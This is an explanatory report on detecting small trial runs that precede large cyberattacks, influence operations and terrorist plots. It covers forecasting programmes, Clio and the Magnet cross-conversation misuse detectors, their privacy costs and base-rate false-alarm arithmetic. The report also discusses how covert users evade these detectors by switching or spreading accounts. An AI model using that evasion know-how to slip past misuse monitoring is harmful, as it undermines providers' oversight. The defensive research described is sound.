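Intrusion researchers have tried to detect attacks before they reach the target. In 2016 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a programme called CAUSE to forecast attacks "hours to weeks earlier than existing methods". IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, argued in Federal News Network's *Forecasting cyber attacks not a rainy day goal for Intel community* that attackers' planning, reconnaissance and "site testing" were detectable. He mentioned attackers' online chatter, their web searches and the black-market prices of zero-days as possible signals.

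The best-documented system from the programme was DARKMENTION, which monitored more than 400 hacker forums and marketplaces. In *DARKMENTION*, Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues (2018) looked for rules that connected discussions there with later attacks on a defence company and a financial company. Under one example rule, the defence company has a 40 to 50% chance of receiving a malicious email exactly three days after forum users mention Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. A warning counted as correct only if it gave the right attack type and day.

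DARKMENTION's warnings came an average of three days before the attacks. Its F1 score was about 45% higher than a simpler system's for one company and 57% higher for the other. These are relative gains, so a 45% increase could mean a rise from 0.20 to 0.29. The tests were short, lasting three months for the defence company and four weeks for the other. Another CAUSE team reported in *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (2018) that outside signals also improved its forecasts for two companies.

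The CAUSE programme provides little evidence about pilots because its attack records covered malicious emails, visits to malicious websites and malware on employees' computers, all of which large companies deal with routinely. A system can forecast the number of such events without detecting anyone's trial of a new method. Robert Rahmer, who ran the programme, told Daly (2019) in an interview that it did not measure how sophisticated the attacks were. He described the signals as promising but individually weak.

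Rare attacks are much harder to learn from than common ones. *Forecasting Cyber Attacks with Imbalanced Data Sets and Different Time Granularities* (2018) found that results depended on the length of the periods over which researchers counted signals and attacks. Rahmer said it was also difficult to turn the companies' incident records into test data, because their security staff used a good deal of judgement when they classified and reported incidents. He expected the research to end in March 2019 with a final analysis.

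More recently, Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026) studied larger attacks in *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*. They collected public warning signs for 54 attacks on power companies, hospitals and other essential services between 2010 and 2024. For comparison, they added 12 cases, mostly serious software flaws, in which nobody reported an attack within 180 days.

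| Public source | Attacks with a signal (of 54) | Comparison cases with a signal (of 12) | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by security companies | 42 | 4 | 24 days |
| Alerts from US-CERT, an American government team | 15 | 0 | 32 days |
| US National Vulnerability Database | 11 | 11 | 62 days |

The vulnerability database had the longest lead time of the three, but it lists flaws whether or not anyone attacks them. It gave a signal for nearly all the comparison cases and only about a fifth of the attacks. The other two sources did better. Emeksiz and colleagues included an attack only if it had at least one public signal on or before the day it happened, so the 54 attacks are not a fair sample for measuring recall. The first two columns also count signals that appeared after the attack. The study had only 12 harmless flaws for its 54 attacks. Real defenders would see many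 more per attack, so a larger share of their alarms would be false.

Public sources gave zero days of warning before MOVEit qualified. Traces of Clop's first tests had been in some customers' logs for 22 months by then, but no public source could have reported them. Public signals mostly reveal known malware, flaws and groups. A trial of an undisclosed flaw on a few servers produces no such signals until somebody investigates.

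### Misuse across conversations on AI services

AI providers hold more of the relevant evidence, but it may be spread across many conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across millions of conversations. A model first summarises each conversation. The system then groups summaries with similar meanings, gives each group a title and arranges the groups so that an analyst can browse them. In the paper's example, processing 100,000 conversations cost less than $50.

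Clio has found coordinated misuse that nobody could have recognised from one conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed the accounts. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Clio also led investigators to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meaning, it grouped some requests that a search for identical text would have missed.

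Tamkin and colleagues describe the first two groups of conversations as large, and don't report how small a network Clio could have found. In their main test, Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations by topic with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. This shows that Clio can describe what people use Claude for, but the test didn't measure how many misuse networks it misses. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. A pilot of a few dozen requests could easily end up in a large group of similar, innocent ones.

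In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested a different approach that follows individual users over time. Experts first list the components that each attack requires. A phishing attack, for example, might need a fake login page, an email and somewhere to host the page. After each conversation, a model records which components the user has obtained. The detector adds these to the user's total from earlier conversations and raises an alarm when the user has a large enough share of the components on any one list. Repeated requests for the same component don't count twice.

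The researchers compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. The scenarios combined failed attempts and ordinary conversations from a public collection with attacks the researchers had generated. Magnet's precision in the table is calculated from its recall and F1.

| What the detector examines | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 96% | 45% | 0.61 |
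| The user's 20 most suspicious messages together | 95% | 72% | 0.82 |
| Components obtained across all conversations (Magnet) | About 95% | 75% | 0.84 |

Most of the benefit came from looking at a user's conversations together, which raised recall from 45% to at least 72% with almost no loss of precision. Magnet's lead over the second method is small, roughly five attack scenarios if about half of all the scenarios were attacks. Harmful use is much rarer on a real service than in a balanced test, so a larger share of the alarms on a real service would be false.

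Magnet might catch a pilot during preparation, before the user has every component. But Isak and Dressman measured whether the detector caught each attack, not how many conversations it needed. They generated only two kinds of attack, phishing and making an incendiary device. The detector also can't recognise an attack that no expert has broken down into components, and operators often run a pilot because their method is new.

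The detector links conversations only through a user's account, and Isak and Dressman leave linking separate accounts to future work. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also assumes that a provider can recognise a returning user, but adds that switching accounts takes time and money and may itself look unusual. Clio's cases show that a provider can sometimes connect accounts through similar requests. This works best when the accounts send many similar requests, as in the large campaigns to copy Claude, and worst when a short trial is spread thinly across a reseller's pool of accounts.

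### What such monitoring costs in privacy

When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude, it discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, because a small group could reveal something about an identifiable person or organisation. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could be extracted from Clio's summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too small a group. Anthropic also instructs the models that write the summaries to leave out private details, and another model removes any group description that still contains them. In a check of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the groups that remained.

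Clio normally hides small groups, which would also hide most pilots, so Anthropic switches off this rule and the final privacy check when it uses Clio to look for misuse. Staff can trace the results of these searches back to individual accounts, and authorised investigators may read flagged conversations. Anthropic limits access to a small number of people and doesn't ban anyone automatically because of Clio's results. Even with these limits, searching for small campaigns removes protections that keep ordinary users anonymous.

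Some of the users these systems flag will be innocent. When Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's results with Anthropic's other safety classifiers, they found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with job applications, network security questions and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. A more sensitive detector would catch more pilot campaigns, but would probably also send more conversations like these to investigators.

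Detectors that follow users over time have to keep records for longer. Magnet never removes a component from a user's record, so if a web developer asks about login pages one year and bulk email the next, both stay on the record. Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless conversations to attacks made little difference to the detectors' results, but they did not follow real users for years. A provider could delete old entries, but it might then miss a patient attacker such as Clop, which waited 13 months between its automated test and the theft.

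Linking accounts would require still more personal data. Isak and Dressman suggest payment details, device fingerprints (technical features that identify a particular computer or phone), login tokens and internet addresses. This data could connect the four weak signals that mean nothing separately, but it could also link the accounts of a journalist or dissident who had good reasons to keep them apart.

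## How often pilots came first, and how often they led to more

The pilot-first rate is the share of large operations that had a pilot, and the growth rate is the share of pilots that grow into large operations. The two rates can be far apart. Suppose that 100 large operations took place in a year, that 60 of them had one pilot each, and that operators ran 500 pilots in all. The pilot-first rate is then 60 / 100 = 60%, and the growth rate is 60 / 500 = 12%.

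A company deciding whether to look for pilots needs the pilot-first rate, because it can catch an operation at the pilot stage only if the operation had one. Analysts who have found a suspected pilot need the growth rate. If they knew only that 60% of large operations began with a pilot, they might give this one a 60% chance of growing, which is five times the true figure.

No public dataset appears to show how often pilots came before influence operations or intrusions, or how often they led to larger ones. The clearest pilots on record are Clop's tests on MOVEit servers, the empty class in SolarWinds' software and the 12,000 requests to Claude. All three led to larger operations, but this 100% rate is unreliable because investigators found the MOVEit and SolarWinds trials by working backwards from the damage, which misses trials that led nowhere. Meta describes none of its 43 influence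 networks as a trial, but it seldom explains how a network began. Pilots do sometimes come before large operations, but there is too little evidence to tell whether they usually do.

### How published cases distort the rates

Published cases are a biased sample in several ways, and the biases don't all shift the estimates in the same direction. The last row below compares the rates with what they would have been if defenders had done nothing.

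| What happens | Pilot-first rate looks | Growth rate looks |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators search for early traces mainly after serious damage | About right, or too high if the worst attacks had more pilots | Too high |
| Old logs no longer exist, or nobody reads them | Too low | Too high or too low |
| Companies publish their most notable cases | Too high or too low | Too high |
| Analysts mistake an operation's ordinary early activity for a trial | Too high | Too high |
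| Researchers leave out accounts with few posts | Too low | Probably too high |
| Defenders stop some pilots | Too low | Too low |

Anthropic chose notable and novel cases for its report, so the report probably underrepresents pilots that led to nothing more. It is harder to predict how this choice affects the share of large operations that appear to have started with a pilot. A rehearsal makes an attack more interesting to write about, but a company may leave out the early history to save space.

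In hindsight, ordinary early activity can look like a trial. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a case study of a mass shooting, mentions a dataset of more than 500 attackers who each showed at least one warning behaviour, and five on average. But studies like this include evidence that investigators found only after the attack. Investigators who search an operation's early history thoroughly enough will likewise probably find something that resembles a trial.

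Researchers who study influence operations often remove the least active accounts, which give a detector little data. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) discarded accounts with fewer than 10 tweets. The Russian accounts in *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (2020) all had at least 20. An operator's disposable account with only three tweets, all testing a slogan, would be missing from both datasets.

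Successful defence also makes pilots look rarer and less dangerous than they are. Suppose defenders in the invented example stop 100 of the 500 pilots, including 20 that would have grown. That leaves 80 large operations, 40 of which began with a pilot. The pilot-first rate falls from 60% to 50%, and the growth rate from 12% to 8%.

### Proving that defenders prevented something

The defenders in that example would know only that they had stopped 100 pilots and that 40 of the other 400 had grown. They wouldn't know that 20 of the 100 would have grown if left alone. From what they know, the growth rate without intervention could be anywhere from 40 / 500 = 8%, if none of the 100 would have grown, to 140 / 500 = 28%, if all of them would have.

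The defenders could assume that the pilots they stopped were like the rest, which gives an estimate of 40 / 400 = 10%. The true figure is 12%, because in this example they happened to stop the more dangerous ones. Real defenders might instead catch mainly clumsy operators whose plans would have failed anyway.

Evidence of an operator's intent can narrow the range, as it did for the criminals whose planned mass attack Google discovered. A single fake account with a few posts provides much less evidence.

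Threat assessors, who judge whether a person is likely to become violent, have compared attackers with people who may have been stopped in time. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* covers 33 North American attackers and 23 people whom the authorities had considered a security concern and managed successfully. The two groups differed significantly on half of the 18 items in a standard checklist. But nobody knows how many of the 23 would have attacked if left alone, and some may have scored lower because the authorities stepped in before further warning signs appeared.

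### Rehearsals and surveillance before terrorist attacks

Terrorism researchers have better records, because police and courts document plots in detail, including failed ones. Some terrorists carry out dry runs. According to *An Information Operations Theory of Domestic Counterterrorism Efforts*, Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, was testing a plan to bomb eleven airliners over the Pacific when Pakistani authorities captured him in 1995. Figures on how often this happens are hard to find, and the nearest ones cover surveillance of the target, which is closer to probing than to a pilot.

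Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues (2021), in *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, drew mainly on American federal court records to study 563 completed, failed or foiled attacks since 1980. For 272 of these, they could date at least one preparation and either the attack or the day planned for it. They found surveillance in 96 of the 272 (35%), and half of that surveillance took place in the last 43 days before the actual or planned attack date. The 35% may be too high for attacks in general, because it leaves out attacks with no dated preparation. If none of the other attacks involved surveillance, the share would be 96 of 563, or 17%.

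*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) reports a higher figure for a European and North American sample, in which 38% of 55 lone attackers had scouted their target in person. This information was missing for another 29%, so the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 38% to 67%. The researchers also chose most of the cases for their unusually full records. Rehearsing an attack usually means going to the target, so dry runs were presumably rarer than surveillance in both studies.

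Smith and colleagues also found that 72% of plots with six or more recorded preparations failed, compared with 31.5% of those with two or fewer. Each extra step, such as a trial, may give the police another chance to notice. But police who infiltrate a plot also learn more about what the plotters did, so foiled plots may just have more complete records. Far-left groups don't fit the pattern, since two-thirds of their attacks involved six or more preparations but only 24% failed.

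The kind of preparation also seems to matter. *Suspicious Preoperational Activities and Law Enforcement* links threats, surveillance, and recruitment or financing to plots that police stopped, but false documents to attacks that succeeded.

None of these studies gives a growth rate. Federal court records leave out people who scouted a building, lost interest and never faced charges. Researchers need a comparison group to find out how often a warning sign leads to nothing, and they seldom have one. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) cites a systematic review that found 50 studies of factors associated with violent extremism, only six of which had a control group.

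Clemmow and colleagues surveyed 2,108 members of the public and compared their answers with records on 125 lone-actor terrorists. Several signs were more common among the terrorists, but the public had experienced stressful situations more often, and no single factor predicted violence.

A third of the attackers Schuurman studied had told someone that they wanted to carry out some kind of attack. But in *The Base Rate Study*, 7.8% of the public said they had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence, and terrorism is so rare that very few of those threats can have led to an attack.

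### Why most alarms would be false

Innocent accounts can make up most of those flagged when an AI provider looks for pilots among a large number of accounts. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which are running pilots. Its detector catches 90% of pilots and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts. It will flag 90 pilots and about 1,000 innocent accounts, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts will be running pilots. If 12% of pilots grow, about 11 of those 90 would become large operations, which is about 1% of all flagged accounts.

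*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the example of a small office network with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. If a detector caught both intrusions but wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless events, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. For two-thirds of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. Catching more intrusions matters much less. At that lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be correct if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions.

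Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting a system by the time half its alarms are false.

But the 8% in the invented example applies to one detector judging each account separately, with no further checks. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

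| Change | Accounts flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,090 | 90 | 8% |
| The detector catches every pilot | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% of innocent accounts instead of 0.1% | 190 | 90 | 47% |
| A second check keeps 90% of the flagged pilots and 5% of the flagged innocent accounts | 131 | 81 | 62% |
| An account counts only if the detector also flags another in its linked group of ten | 99 | 90 | 91% |
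| A tip narrows the search to 1,000 accounts, ten of them running pilots | 10 | 9 | 90% |

The second check could be as simple as searching social media for text the account produced. At ten minutes each, checking all 1,090 accounts would take one person about 182 hours. The row on linked accounts assumes that every account belongs to a group of ten, linked for instance by a shared payment card, and that the 100 pilot accounts make up ten such groups.

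These improvements depend on innocent accounts triggering alarms independently. Thirty students on a network security course might all send suspicious requests from the same university. The detector would flag them together, and the link between them would make them look more suspicious. A detector that requires a link between accounts also misses any pilot that uses only one.

An alarm with a precision of 8% rarely justifies banning an account, but it may justify keeping the account's records longer or monitoring its later activity. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* works out how long a defender should wait before acting on an alarm when few users are hackers. In simulations, a simplified version of this waiting rule outperformed several common policies, including acting after a fixed number of alarms.

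But the operator could harm someone while investigators wait, and the fastest AI-run attacks are over within hours. Smith and colleagues note that police investigating a terrorist plot face the same choice between stepping in immediately and letting the plot continue so they can collect more evidence.

### Data that would give both rates

Twitter's archive comes closest to a record of influence operations from their start. According to *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), the company has released over 141 datasets on operations from 21 countries, including every tweet each account had posted since its creation. Researchers could search the early tweets for small trials. However, the archive covers only operations that Twitter caught, and an operation may be older than its surviving accounts. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* combines all the campaigns from each country. This works for testing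 detectors, but it hides whether a small campaign came before a large one.

To estimate how often large operations began with a pilot, companies would have to select the operations by size, before anyone looked for pilots. For each one, they would report how far back the records went and whether investigators found a pilot, found none or could not tell. A random sample of 50 operations would give a rough estimate. If the true rate were 60%, the estimate would usually be within 14 percentage points of it.

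To estimate the growth rate, companies would instead have to start from the pilots and list every case that met a fixed definition, including those that led to nothing further. For each case, they would record the date of the first alarm, what the defender did and what happened afterwards. They would need to follow each case for at least two years, since Clop waited 22 months between its first known test and the theft. With 200 pilots and a true growth rate of 12%, the estimate would usually be within about five percentage points of that figure. To measure precision as well, companies would have to publish how many accounts they had examined and how many alarms were false.

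Running a new detector over old records is a safer way to study pilots than letting them continue, which would put people at risk. The detector would find some pilots that nobody noticed at the time, and researchers could use later records to see which of them grew. Companies would still have to compare records, because an operator may run a trial on one service and the main operation on another.

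Platforms and AI providers could release coded records of suspected pilots without publishing customers' data, although they would first have to agree on what counts as a pilot. *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, by Gill, Corner and colleagues, used records prepared in this way. British police analysts coded confidential files on 49 people who had carried out or planned attacks, removed the identifying details and passed the results to university researchers. In 63% of cases, a bystander had witnessed some of the planning or preparation.
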